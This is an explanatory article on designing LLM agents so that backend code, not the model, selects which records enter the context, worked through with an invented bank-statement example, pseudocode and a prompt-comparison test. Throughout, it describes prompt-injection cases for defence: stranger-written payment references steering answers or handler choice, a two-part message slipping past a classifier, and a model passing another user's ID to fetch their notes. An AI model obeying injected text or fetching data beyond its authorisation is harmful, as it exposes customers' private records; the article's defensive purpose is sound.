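# Separating retrieval from presentation in LLM agents: the backend chooses the data, the model describes it

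## What is being separated from what?

Separating retrieval from presentation is a way of building applications in which a large language model (LLM) answers questions about stored records, such as bank payments or medical results. Ordinary code fetches the records relevant to a request, and the model describes them. The model may leave some records out, but it cannot fetch more. In the main alternative, the model also helps retrieve the records by filling in search values, which code checks against set limits.

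An LLM writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far. The AI company Anthropic defines context as the set of tokens that go into the model when it produces output. In an application of this kind, the context usually holds the developer's instructions, the user's message and some data. Training gives a model general knowledge, but details such as one customer's April payments can reach its answer only through the context.

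Retrieval is the step in which software fetches stored information and copies it into the model's context. The best-known form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) describes RAG as software that cuts documents into chunks, turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and gives the model the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This works for "What is our company's return policy?" but not for "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?", because no document contains the answer and a database has to compute it. Questions about a bank account also need computed answers, so retrieval here mostly means a database query.

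A model cannot run a query by itself. It can produce a tool call, which is structured, machine-readable output that names a function and supplies its arguments. The surrounding software reads the call, runs the function and returns the result. *Large Language Model-Assisted Framework for BSM Model Building* (2026) describes a clear example, a tool for particle physicists. The model translates a physicist's description of a theory into the input format the code expects, the code does all the algebra, and the model formats the result. Software in which a model works through such calls, often several in a row, is an LLM agent.

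An LLM agent's instructions and data share one context. This allows prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in a user's message or in retrieved data as an instruction. According to Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, attackers may use it to extract protected data, trigger tools without permission or distort the answer. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on database queries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is too reassuring. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* points out that a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent line between data and instructions, so programmers may never be able to block prompt injection as they can SQL injection. If that is right, a designer who wants firm limits has to enforce them outside the model.

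### The two decisions

Answering a question about stored data requires deciding which data enters the model's context and how to describe it. A freely acting agent leaves both decisions to the model. The separation moves the first to the backend, the application's own server code and databases, which run fixed rules and hold the access rights. A handler is a backend function that a programmer has written for one kind of request, with a fixed query and a fixed list of fields. Backend selection is the design in which only handlers determine which data enters the context. The records and fields they supply for one request are the selected data.

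*From Conceptual EneMonIE to an Executable Backend* (Lesage, Lô and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system for monitoring energy news that follows the same division. It places the model after retrieval, which "limits its authority to presentation and synthesis". When a user asks about the stored articles, code scores each one by how often the question's words occur in its title, summary and text, and passes the best matches to the model. The user's wording therefore affects which articles are retrieved, but the model does not. If no model is available, the program prints an extract of the same evidence.

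The model still has some judgement over content. It can mention only three of five figures, or pick the two payments that seem relevant from a list of twenty. This is narrowing, which means choosing a subset of the data the backend selected. Narrowing can produce a bad answer, but it cannot add a new record to the context.

Two common precautions resemble the separation but do much less. One is to instruct the model to answer only from the evidence supplied. Lesage and colleagues use such an instruction, and it may well help, but it concerns the description and depends on the model following it. The other is an access check at login. A bank customer has the right to see years of her own statements, so the check will allow all of them, including those unrelated to her question.

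### An invented bank customer

Take an invented example. A customer opens her bank's app and asks why this month's card bill is higher than the last one. The bank's records hold these totals:

| Category | March | April | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groceries | £410 | £430 | +£20 |
| Travel | £120 | £505 | +£385 |
| Other | £710 | £740 | +£30 |
| Total | £1,240 | £1,675 | +£435 |

A good answer is that the bill rose by £435 and that travel accounts for £385 of the increase, a little under nine tenths. These totals contain no text from strangers, but they are calculated from individual payments, some of which carry a reference, a line of free text that a stranger typed. Most references are ordinary, but a stranger could type a sentence addressed to the bank's model, and if that line reaches the context, it is a possible prompt injection.

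Designers can give the model more or less freedom in answering her. Four designs, in order of increasing freedom, treat the question as follows:

| Design | What the model decides about retrieval | What happens to the bank question |
|---|---|---|
| Handler tied to a button or screen | Nothing | The customer presses "Compare with last month" and the model describes the totals above. |
| Model picks among handlers | Which handler runs | The customer types her question, the model picks the comparison handler, and the same totals arrive. |
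| Bounded parameters | Some query values, within a range that code enforces | The model requests both months, then April's travel payments, and can name the ones behind the £505. |
| Free querying | The whole query or search, within the user's access rights | The model writes its own queries and can follow the rise into merchants, old statements or payment references. |

The first two are both forms of backend selection, since in each a handler fixes the query and the fields. The second also lets the user type a question instead of finding the right button. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern and liken it to an "LLM-modulated 'switch' statement", after the programming construct that jumps to one of a fixed list of branches. They describe the pattern as immune to prompt injection, but in their strict version the results of an action never go back to the model.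 The bank's model does read the totals in order to describe them, so the claim of immunity does not fully apply to it. In another of their patterns, which is closer to the bank's case, software deletes the user's message from the context after it has been used to choose the query, and the model then words the result without seeing the message.

With bounded parameters, the model supplies values such as a month or a category, much as an agent would fill the placeholders in the prewritten SQL query that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The model should never supply the user's identity. In every sound version of these designs, code takes it from the login session, so no wording of a question can make one customer's request run as another's. How tightly code should limit the other values is a separate question.

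In free querying, the agent writes its own queries instead of using prewritten ones. The SQL agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take as a case study works out which databases and tables are relevant, writes the queries, runs program code on the results, and revises the queries and code until it judges the answer sufficient. Someone who doesn't know SQL can get a great deal out of such an agent, but so can an attacker if there are no other safeguards.

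The difference between the designs is easier to measure in terms of reachable data, meaning everything the model could obtain through some permitted choice of parameters or queries. With the comparison button, the model can reach six category totals and their sums. If the bank lets the model choose any of the last 24 months and any of the three categories, the model can reach 72 category totals, even though answering this customer takes only six. With free querying, the model can reach whatever the access rights allow. A security reviewer has to consider all the reachable data, because an attack need not resemble an ordinary request.

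### Two older ideas

Researchers were separating the choice of content from its wording long before LLMs. The field of natural language generation studies programs that turn data into text, such as weather reports from forecast tables. *Building applied natural language generation systems* (Reiter and Dale, 1997) divides the work into basic tasks, from content determination to linguistic realisation, and *Natural Language Generation* (Van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) restates the division. Content determination decides what information to communicate. Surface realisation, the last task, converts an abstract representation of the message into sentences. The tasks in between are ordering the material, choosing words, deciding how to refer to things, and grouping facts into sentences.

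The early systems ran these tasks as a one-way pipeline. In *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?* (1994), Reiter examined five of them and found that all passed information only forwards, whatever linguistic theory their builders held. He attributed this to engineering. A one-way chain of N modules has N − 1 interfaces, while a system in which each module sends information to every other has N(N − 1). With five modules, that is 4 interfaces versus 20, and each one can introduce bugs. Critics of the pipeline replied that some wording choices depend on information from several stages at once, and Reiter acknowledged that there was truth in this.

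One design in Reiter's survey comes very close to backend selection. Eduard Hovy let the application program decide what to communicate and left the text generator only to organise and phrase it. Reiter found no other surveyed builder who did this. The others apparently thought that choosing content and arranging it were too closely related to separate. Their concern still applies, because a one-way pipeline has no step for fetching more data once the writing has begun. A person explaining the bank bill would notice, halfway through the sentence about travel, that the customer will want to know which trip it was, and would look it up.

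Two years later, Reiter noted in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* that one of the simplest and most common methods was to hard-code the choice of content in an ordinary programming language. The result might lack flexibility, but for texts with a standard content and structure this could be the most effective method. A handler fixes the choice of content in code in much the same way.

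Reiter observed that sentence planning in older systems does not change the information content: it turns "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one sentence about Sam. An LLM does not guarantee this. Given the bank totals, it could write that the customer's spring holiday pushed up the bill, although no holiday appears in the figures. This is partly because an LLM does several of the old tasks at once. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) uses "tactical generation" for sentence planning and realisation together; an LLM does both, and it also orders the material and may leave some out. Van Miltenburg and Lin write that rule-based programs tend to produce correct text that may read stiffly, while neural ones tend to produce fluent text that may be wrong, and that it remains unclear how to guarantee both correctness and fluency. Some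 builders keep the old division and use a model only for the last stage, as Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) do for summaries of sleep data in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*.

The other idea comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which they compare to the military rule of need-to-know. They also describe protected subsystems, which are bundles of programs and data in which outsiders can reach the data only by calling the programs at specified entry points. The bank's first and second designs both have this structure, with a language model as the outside caller and a handler as the entry point.

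Least privilege applies to programs as well as to users. The customer has the right to see all her statements, but the program that explains one bill needs only two months of totals. A model that queries freely under her login therefore stays within her rights but has access to far more data than its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle because it limits damage from accidents as well as attacks, and because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Ahmed's modern counterpart for agents that query databases is that untrusted model output must not be able to enlarge the authorised set of data.

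The principle of least privilege has gaps when the program is a language model. It assumes that someone can say in advance what the job needs, but a typed question often leaves that open. "Why is my bill higher?" might require totals, a list of payments, or the date of an annual fee, and whoever writes the handler has to guess which. Least privilege also doesn't govern what a program does with information it was allowed to receive. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control over information after its release as a separate and harder goal, and found the few existing mechanisms for it incomplete. They also warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could create "false confidence in the system as a whole". A bank that has made it impossible for the model to fetch a wrong record may be tempted to stop checking what the model writes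 about the records it receives.

### Where designers part

Most designers would accept that code should hold the access rights. They disagree, for reasons of security, usefulness and truthful description, about how much else it should control.

Security depends on what an attacker, or a plain error by the model, can achieve with the reachable data. Fixed handlers keep that data small, though some attacks remain possible because even a small selection may include text written by a stranger. But fixed handlers also make the agent less useful. When the bank customer follows up with "Which trip was that?", the comparison handler cannot answer, whereas a model allowed to choose parameters within set bounds can request the April travel payments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same problem in a customer-service chatbot with a fixed list of permitted requests. The chatbot wrongly blocks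 a harmless question if the developers did not foresee it and it resembles nothing on the list.

Truthful description is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which the selected data support the model's description. None of the four designs guarantees it, because a model can misreport the £385 however it received the figure. A small experiment by Ahmed shows that safer retrieval need not make answers more accurate. Two agents received the same 21 synthetic questions, already parsed. One translated each question directly into a query and ran it, committing seven authorisation violations. The other added policy checks and validation between those two steps and committed none. On the questions that both chose to answer, each was correct 90 per cent of the time. Lesage and colleagues list independent testing of retrieval and faithfulness as a benefit of their layout, but their preliminary trial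 used seven invented documents and no language model, so it did not measure faithfulness.

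## How does the backend choose the data?

In backend selection, a programmer decides what the model will see before any customer asks a question. The decision takes the form of a handler, and the one behind the bank's "Compare with last month" button can be short. This pseudocode runs from the press of the button to the finished screen:

```
when the customer presses "Compare with last month":

    user   = session.customer_id             # from the login
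    months = [last_month(), this_month()]    # from the server's clock

    rows = database.run(
        "SELECT month, category, SUM(amount) AS total
         FROM card_payments
         WHERE customer_id = ? AND month IN (?, ?)
         GROUP BY month, category
         ORDER BY month, category
         LIMIT 7",
        user, months)

    if count(rows) > 6: stop and report an error

    facts  = add_changes_and_shares(rows)    # travel: +385, 89% of the rise
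    packet = to_json(facts)
    text   = model.write(instructions, packet, tools = none)

    show(table(facts), text)
```

The session identity fills the first placeholder in the query. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide to connecting its models to a developer's own code, advises more generally against making a model fill in arguments that the code already has. For example, if a customer has already picked an order to refund from a menu, the refund tool should take no parameters, and code should pass the order number.

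The query never changes, and it names the three fields it returns. Developers often convert the whole database record to text as a shortcut, but this sends every column, including any added later. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023), a security vendor's guide to a well-known list of software risks, advises developers to avoid such generic conversion and name the specific properties to return. The bank's query should leave out the payment reference, because strangers can write in it.

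Two months and three categories make six rows. The query has a limit of seven, so the code can detect an unexpected extra row and stop instead of silently dropping a category. The limit has to apply after the payments are summed. If the programmer limited the query to 100 payments before summing them, a customer with 130 payments would get a total that was too low, and nothing in the model's context would reveal the error.

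Code then does the arithmetic, as it does in the sleep tool that Cheng and colleagues built. In one of their example records, code compares a night's heart-rate variability of 34.2 milliseconds with a baseline of 41.3, computes a 17 per cent fall and picks this measure to report before the model writes anything. The bank's code packs its results as JSON, a text format of labelled values, so the model receives the number 385 with a label identifying it as the change in travel spending. Cheng and colleagues argue that code should build such a packet as well as compute its contents.

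The model receives the instructions and the packet once and has no tools. In OpenAI's API, a developer can withhold tools by supplying no functions or by setting `tool_choice` to "none". The model can then return only text. Code draws the table from its own figures and prints the text beside it, so if the model misreports a figure, the correct one is at least on the same screen. In some designs, code also inserts the figures into the sentences.

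### What the model's output can change

Let *u* be the session identity, *h* the handler, and *D* the contents of the database at the time of the request, including the date. The selected data are then:

S = h(u, D)

Nothing the model produces appears on the right-hand side. Whatever it writes about the card bill, S stays the same.

Many systems that describe themselves as permission-aware do not have this property. Curiosity's *RAG and agent architecture*, a software vendor's documentation, shows a tool for finding old support tickets. The model writes the search text, and code runs the search under the user's access rights and returns at most ten tickets. The design appears to meet Curiosity's hard constraint that the model never decides what the user may read, but the model's search text still determines which of the permitted tickets enter the context. In this design, S = h(u, D, q),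 where *q* comes from the model.

Sometimes a customer needs only part of S. Suppose another handler supplies her twenty April card payments, and code labels them p1 to p20. She asks which ones belong to her trip. Instead of writing out the payments, the model returns a set of labels, T = {p4, p9, p31}. Code displays only S ∩ T, the records that are in both sets:

```
show(every record in S whose label is in T)
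```

The code displays payments p4 and p9 and ignores the label p31, which matches nothing in S. Because S ∩ T is always a subset of S, the model can only narrow the set of records displayed. This rule covers only the records that the code displays. If the model also writes a sentence about the trip, that sentence could contain an invented payment.

The alternative is to let the model copy out the payments it considers relevant. The strongest recent models copy well. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source exactly, as did 98.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0 per cent of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did. A bank that wants a cheap, fast model for a routine screen may well choose a smaller one. Larger models have also made copying mistakes. In an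 example from *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-5 was asked for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage and returned sentences that weren't contiguous in the original.

Identifiers would be easier to check than copied text even if the model copied perfectly. Code only has to test whether a label is in S, whereas copied text may differ from the record by a comma, a rounded amount or a changed payee, and the programmer has to decide which differences matter. With labels, code also takes the amount and the payee from the database, so the model can't alter them. Octus' *Building a model to read deal emails* applies the same idea to web links, which the company's earlier system had trouble with. Code now hides each link from the model and re-attaches it afterwards.

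The labels should be short and valid for one request only. Real account or transaction numbers would put more private data in the context than the task requires, and a number left over from another request might match a record by chance. Labels cannot prevent a bad choice within S. If the model returns p14 when it should have returned p4, the customer sees the wrong payment and the code cannot detect the error. A line such as "2 of 20 payments shown", with a link to the rest, would at least let the customer check.

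### The unchanged-prompt test

If S depends only on the user, the handler and the data the handler is meant to read, changing anything else in the database should not change the prompt. A tester can check this by altering every record outside S, pressing the same button as the same customer, and comparing the two prompts byte for byte.

The idea has a formal basis in database security. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Blockaid*, describe a program that sits between a web application and its database and blocks any query that could reveal more than a policy allows. The policy is a set of views, which are queries that define what a given user may see. An application satisfies what they call noninterference if it gives the same output on any two databases for which all the views return the same results. For the bank, the prompt takes the place of the output:

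if V(u, D₁) = V(u, D₂), then prompt(h, u, D₁) = prompt(h, u, D₂)

V is a written definition of what handler *h* should supply. It has to be much narrower than the customer's access rights, or a handler that sent years of her statements to the model would pass the test. V also can't be derived from the handler's own query, or it will repeat any mistakes in the query that the tester is trying to find.

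For the comparison button, V is the six monthly totals. The tester fills a database with invented customers, freezes the clock, runs the handler and saves the prompt. She then changes all other customers' payments, this customer's January and February payments, and the merchant names and references on all of this customer's payments, but keeps the amounts, dates and categories for March and April. For a stricter test, she can also split a £40 grocery payment into two of £20, which leaves the totals unchanged. When she runs the handler again, the new prompt must match the saved one. Because the test stops before the model call, it costs little to run and gives a definite result, so a developer can run it after every code change.

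The test catches some ordinary but serious mistakes. If a programmer forgets the condition on `customer_id`, the totals include other customers' payments and the prompts differ. The prompts also differ if someone replaces the three fields with whole payment records, because the altered references then appear. The test can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the instructions or rows that arrive in a different order each time. The pseudocode sorts the rows partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues assume for simplicity that an application's output is deterministic, but the bank's developers have to make the prompt deterministic themselves.

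When a handler has a row limit, changing a row outside S can bring it into S. Suppose a handler supplies the ten largest payments of the month. If the tester raises the eleventh from £30 to £3,000, it moves into the top ten and the prompt rightly changes. The formal version avoids this problem by considering only pairs of databases on which V gives the same result, so the tester may change the eleventh payment's amount only to a value that keeps it below the tenth.

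If the prompts differ and the tester can't trace the difference to something harmless, that proves data outside V reached the model. Matching prompts are weaker evidence, because the definition covers all possible pairs of databases and the tester has tried only one. Testing many random alterations makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. No program can settle the question in every case, either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a related problem, whether a query's answer always follows from a set of views, is undecidable even for fairly simple queries, and Blockaid sometimes has to reject harmless queries. A bank with eight fixed queries has an easier task, because a reviewer can also read all eight.

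Like Blockaid, the test also assumes that the login identified the right person and that nobody learns anything from side channels, such as how long a reply takes. It cannot show that S is the right data. A handler that compares February with April by mistake, counts refunds as spending or leaves out pending payments will produce the same wrong prompt twice, and the test will pass if V contains the same mistake. The bank therefore also needs ordinary tests, with known payments and an expected rise of £435. The reverse test is useful too. It adds £10 to an April travel payment and checks that the packet shows £515 for travel and a rise of £445, which would expose a handler that returned stale figures.

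### Who picks the handler?

The clearest case is a button, because the customer picks the handler herself and no program has to interpret her words. If the bank offers a text box instead, it needs something to turn "Why is my bill higher?" into a choice of handler, and S depends on that choice.

The simplest option is a rule in code, such as one that sends any message containing "bill" and "higher" to the comparison handler. Rules are predictable and easy to test, but this one would miss "Did April cost me more than March?", which contains neither word. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a more flexible method for their chatbot, which has a fixed list of permitted requests. Code converts each listed request and the incoming message to embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning, and executes a request if its embedding is close enough to the message's. An attacker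 can still craft a message whose embedding is close to the wrong request's, but the developers would presumably have put only safe requests on the list.

A trained classifier can also choose the data, but it may assign a single label to a message with two parts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this problem in a furniture shop's chatbot that uses a classifier to refuse off-topic questions. An attacker puts a furniture question and an unrelated one in the same message, and the classifier lets both through. When the classifier instead picks a handler, the unrelated part brings in no extra data. It can still affect the answer if the model sees the full message, so some designs remove the message before the model writes the answer.

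The remaining option is to let the model choose. The bank could describe eight handlers to it, such as a comparison of two months, a list of recent payments, upcoming fees and standing orders, and accept only a handler's name in reply. The handlers would take no arguments. OpenAI recommends its "strict" setting, which makes the model's calls follow the developer's defined format. For accuracy, it also suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, well above the eight needed here.

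S now depends on the model's output in one respect:

S = hᵢ(u, D), where the model chooses i from 1 to 8

A misled model can therefore obtain only one of eight predetermined data sets, all belonging to the logged-in customer. Choosing one of eight conveys three bits of information (2³ = 8), which isn't enough to specify a customer number, a date or a merchant. With bounded parameters, the model also chooses query values, so it can convey more.

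The limit of one data set holds only if code enforces it. By default, OpenAI's models may call several functions in one turn and more after seeing the results, so the model could retrieve all eight data sets. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits each turn to at most one call, and removing the tools from the next request prevents further calls.

Someone should review each handler as if an attacker will choose it. Seven handlers might return only totals and dates, while an eighth lists recent payments, including references written by strangers. An attacker who manipulates the choice of handler could bring that text into a conversation about fees, so the whole menu is as risky as the payments handler.

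Ordinary mistakes are probably more common than attacks. If the model sends "Why is my bill higher?" to the fees handler, the customer may get a correct statement about her annual fee that doesn't answer her question. If code wrote a heading such as "Card spending, March and April", she could see which question the bank had answered. There should also be a way to choose no handler. The AI Alliance's *How the pipeline actually works* (2026) describes a prototype for analysing electronics sales that classifies each question before any data workflow runs. If the question is about something else, the model answers from general knowledge without starting the workflow. Without this step, the backend would run its analysis on questions its designers never intended it to handle.

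### Follow-up questions

After reading about the £385, the customer types "Which trip was that?" The application could choose the handler that lists her April payments, which would include the answer. But it also has to decide what to do with the data from her first question.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an application that wants a continuous conversation sends the earlier parts again. Dex (2025), in *12 Factor Agents*, an essay on building agents for paying customers, describes the usual loop: the model names the next step, code carries it out, code appends the result to the context, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's sample code likewise adds each function's output to a growing list and sends the whole list with the next call. After *k* questions, the model has in its context:

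S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ

Suppose the customer's third question is when her annual fee is due. The fees handler supplies one date, and taken alone, the handler passes the unchanged-prompt test. But the actual prompt also contains six totals from the first question and twenty payments, with their references, from the second. If one of those references contains a prompt injection, it can distort the answer about fees. If the model also picks the handlers, the injection can influence which data set the backend retrieves next. The payment references are in the prompt because developers of chat applications include earlier turns by default, not because anyone decided that the model should have them for a question about fees.

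*SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working across many queries, discusses tracking the problem by labelling each piece of information for how confidential and how trustworthy it is. The context's label combines the labels of everything the planning model has seen, so one untrusted payment reference would lower the trustworthiness of the whole conversation, even if the later questions were harmless.

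A bank can avoid the build-up by creating a new context for each question, using only the current handler's data. Dex recommends that developers control what goes into the context, and lists filtering out sensitive data as one benefit. But a follow-up such as "Which trip was that?" makes no sense without the first answer. The code can write a short note, such as "previous topic: travel, April", and carry it forward, which is often enough to pick the next handler. Keeping the model's earlier answers is riskier, because they repeat figures from S₁ in prose, and a filter that removes old records will miss them.

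Some products will need the full history, and they should treat the union as the selected data and test it as such. The prompt for the second question then includes the model's answer to the first, which may be worded differently on each run, so the tester has to replay a recorded answer to ensure that any difference comes from the database. Zhang and colleagues had an easier problem. The web applications they studied handle each request independently, so Blockaid can clear its record of earlier queries when a request ends. A conversation has no such natural endpoint, though a bank should at least discard the history when the customer logs out.

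### Microsoft's shift logs

The same reasoning applies to individual fields of a record. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (June 2026) describes a prototype that turns industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. In the first version, one prompt gave the model the entire log and asked for the entire summary. Every output was valid JSON, but each had at least one required section missing or empty. The next crew could have seen no pending tasks listed because the model had dropped them.

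The engineers then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and asked whether it corresponded one to one with a value already in the log. This took hours rather than days, and for more than half the fields the answer was yes. They recorded the results in a file that marks each field either as one that code must copy or as one that requires the model. The new pipeline follows that file in four passes:

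| Pass | Carried out by | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | Copies timestamps, entry identifiers, severity levels and descriptions, and puts the events in order |
| 2 | Model | Decides which section each log entry belongs in and fills in the fields that require judgement, such as the type of event |
| 3 | Code | Joins the results of the first two passes by entry identifier |
| 4 | Model | Links each conclusion in the finished summary to log entries and rates its confidence |

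The third pass works much like the bank's intersection rule. Code builds each record from the original log entry and adds only the fields the model was supposed to supply. If the model also returns a severity level that differs from the operator's, the code uses the operator's and logs the discrepancy. The published code raises an error if the model invents an identifier, whereas the bank's rule would silently ignore it. An error seems better for a summary that has to be complete, because an invented identifier may mean that a real entry is missing.

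Unlike in backend selection, the model in this pipeline reads the raw log, including whatever operators typed into it, so code has more control over the summary's contents than over the model's input. A misleading line in the log could affect how the model classifies an entry, but it couldn't change a copied timestamp.

Microsoft tested the pipeline on 15 synthetic logs. At first, 47 per cent of the summaries contained all the required sections. Every failure came from a shift in which the operator had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the code to note in any empty section what had been checked and that nothing was found. The share then rose to 73 per cent and later to 100, where it stayed when they switched to another model. The copied fields matched the log in every test.

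These results are encouraging about reliability, but the headline figure measures only whether the required sections exist and aren't empty. Part of the improvement came from having code write "nothing to report" entries. The original 0 per cent may make the earlier results look worse than they were, because the check counted an empty section as a failure even if nothing had happened. Microsoft did not report how often the model put an entry in the right section or chose the right type of event. The logs were synthetic, no subject-matter experts had checked the sorting of the fields, and Microsoft calls the fourth pass the least validated part of the system.

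## What if the model chooses retrieval parameters within limits?

The comparison handler cannot answer "Which trip was that?" because it returns only totals. The bank could write a new handler for each such question. Or it could use the bounded-parameters design, in which the bank writes a single function that lists card payments and the model fills in the month and the category.

The month can be any of the last 12. The six spending categories are groceries, travel, eating out, shopping, bills and entertainment (the comparison table added up the last four as "Other"). A seventh value, "all", covers every payment. In pseudocode:

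```
payments(month, category):                  # the model fills in both

    user = session.customer_id              # from the login

    if month not in last_12_months():       reject the call
    if category not in the seven values:    reject the call
    if calls_for_this_question() > 3:       reject the call

    rows = database.run(
        "SELECT date, merchant, category, amount
         FROM card_payments
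         WHERE customer_id = ? AND month = ?
           AND (? = 'all' OR category = ?)
         ORDER BY date
         LIMIT 101",
        user, month, category, category)

    if count(rows) > 100: report that the list is too long
    return rows, with a total for each category
```

When the customer asks why her bill went up, the model can request all payments for March and then all payments for April. The results show that travel spending rose from £120 to £505. When she asks which trip that was, the model requests April's "travel" payments and gets a £310 flight and a £195 hotel. Nobody at the bank had to foresee the second question. But the model has to subtract £120 from £505 itself, unless a programmer adds a function for that, and it reads individual payments to answer the first question when six totals would have been enough.

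With 12 months and seven categories, there are 12 × 7 = 84 possible calls. If *m* is the month and *c* the category, the selected data for one call are:

S = h(u, D, m, c)

The 84 calls let the model reach a year of the customer's own card payments, or about 240 payments if she makes 20 a month. The 12 calls with "all" return all of these payments, and the other 72 return parts of the same lists.

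| | Comparison handler | `payments` function |
|---|---|---|
| Values the model chooses | None | Month and category |
| Possible calls | 1 | 84 |
| Result of one call | Six totals | Up to a month of payments |
| Reachable data | Six totals | About 240 payments |
| "Which trip was that?" | No answer | A flight and a hotel |

Looser limits on parameters can multiply the possible calls without making more data reachable. Suppose the bank let the model choose any start and end date within the year instead of a month. There would be 66,795 date ranges and, with seven categories, 467,565 possible calls, but they would reach the same 240 payments. The function would be harder to test thoroughly, though. A tester can run the unchanged-prompt test on all 84 calls in the monthly version, but with nearly half a million she would probably take a sample, and with a free-text search box she could never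 try every input.

### Where code enforces the limits

The month and the category must each come from a list of allowed values (an enumeration). The model provider's software can enforce this list while the model writes the call, but the backend should check the values again, partly because the list of months changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends that code convert each value to a standard form, so that "Apr" and "april" both become "April", and then check its type and range before running anything.

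Enumerations work for seven categories but not for very long lists. Elastic, which sells search software, describes a shop with 17,000 product categories, too many to send to a model with every question. The bank would have the same problem if it let the model choose a merchant. Code would then have to match a name such as "Northern" to a record, and it might find both a railway and a café. Ahmed recommends that code first remove any candidates the user isn't allowed to see, then accept a match only if it is the only one left, and otherwise ask the user. The removal comes first because a list of candidates can itself reveal records.

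The application, rather than the model, supplies the customer's identity. In LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide to a library for building LLM applications, the application attaches the user's ID to the tool, so the ID does not appear in the tool description the model receives.

Firebase's *Securing AI agents and tool calls* shows how letting the model supply a user ID can expose another person's data. In its example, a notes app has a tool that takes a user ID, and the developer puts the logged-in user's ID in the prompt. When a user asks for the notes of user 1234, the model passes 1234 to the tool, which runs with administrator access and returns a stranger's notes. Firebase's solution is to give the tool no parameters and take the ID from the verified login token. It also advises calling the database with the user's own credentials, in case someone finds another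 way to change the ID. Google's *AuthServices* describes software that keeps the parameter but overwrites its value with a field from the user's login token.

Models can also retrieve the wrong person's data without an attacker. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent on a test shopping site for one customer's completed orders and spending over four months. The agent filtered the orders by status and date but not by customer. It returned another customer's results and did not detect the error. The model cannot make this mistake in the bank's function.

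The query template is another limit. Its SQL is fixed, and the database treats anything in a placeholder as a value, never as a command. The template also fixes the fields, so the model cannot retrieve the payment reference. Some products, such as a Google Cloud service, write queries from natural language but let developers specify the exact SQL for particular types of question.

Row-level security repeats the identity check inside the database. *Row Security Policies*, in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, explains that an administrator can attach a condition to a table, for example requiring each row to belong to the current user. With few exceptions, the database tests this condition on every row before it applies anything in the query itself. If a programmer accidentally deletes `customer_id = ?` from the bank's template, the function still returns only this customer's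 payments. If an administrator turns on row security but forgets to write a policy, ordinary users get no rows.

Some accounts bypass these policies, including superusers and normally the table's owner, so the agent should not connect through either. A query for someone else's payments returns an empty list instead of an error, and a model could describe that as "no payments found". The policy restricts only whose rows a query can return, so a request for the customer's own payments from six years ago will pass unless the bank adds a date limit to the condition.

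PostgreSQL's simplest examples identify users by their database login, but a bank is unlikely to want a separate login for each of a million customers. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes an alternative that uses views, which are stored queries that other queries can treat as tables. The application connects through one shared login and passes the customer's ID separately from the query, and the view returns only rows with that ID. Google Cloud recommends these views for SQL written by a model. If an airline passenger asks "Where is my bag?", the query can return only rows linked to her, even if the model writes it badly.

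The remaining limits cap the number of payments and calls. The function returns at most 100 payments and, like the comparison handler, allows one extra row to detect a longer list. With at most three calls per question, the model can read no more than three months of payments before it answers. The call limit doesn't reduce the reachable data, because the model can pick any three months and the count restarts with the next question, but it does slow down a runaway agent or an attacker who combines permitted queries to infer a secret. A bank could also suspend an agent automatically when it exceeds a threshold. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend such automatic cut-offs.

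### A permitted value can be the wrong one

Suppose in April the customer asks how her spending compares with last April. The list runs from May to April, so it contains only one April. A model that requests April twice will get the same payments twice, and may tell her her spending has not changed. Every check passes, because both calls have valid values, the right customer and a correct query.

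*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a format check helps little with such errors. It compared tool calls from several models with and without a constraint that forces the output into the required format. The Llama and Mistral models it tested produced valid calls every time even without the constraint, which improved their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the constraint raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The 5.5-point gain probably came from calls that had been right but badly formatted. A stronger model would presumably choose the right month more often, but not because of the constraint.

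The models differed more in how often they correctly refrained from calling a function, with accuracy ranging from 46 to 91.5 per cent. This suggests that the bank should add a "none of these" value, like the option to choose no handler. The bank can also put the year in each month's name, so that a request for last year's April would fall outside the list and fail visibly. A heading written by code would again help, by showing the month and category the model chose.

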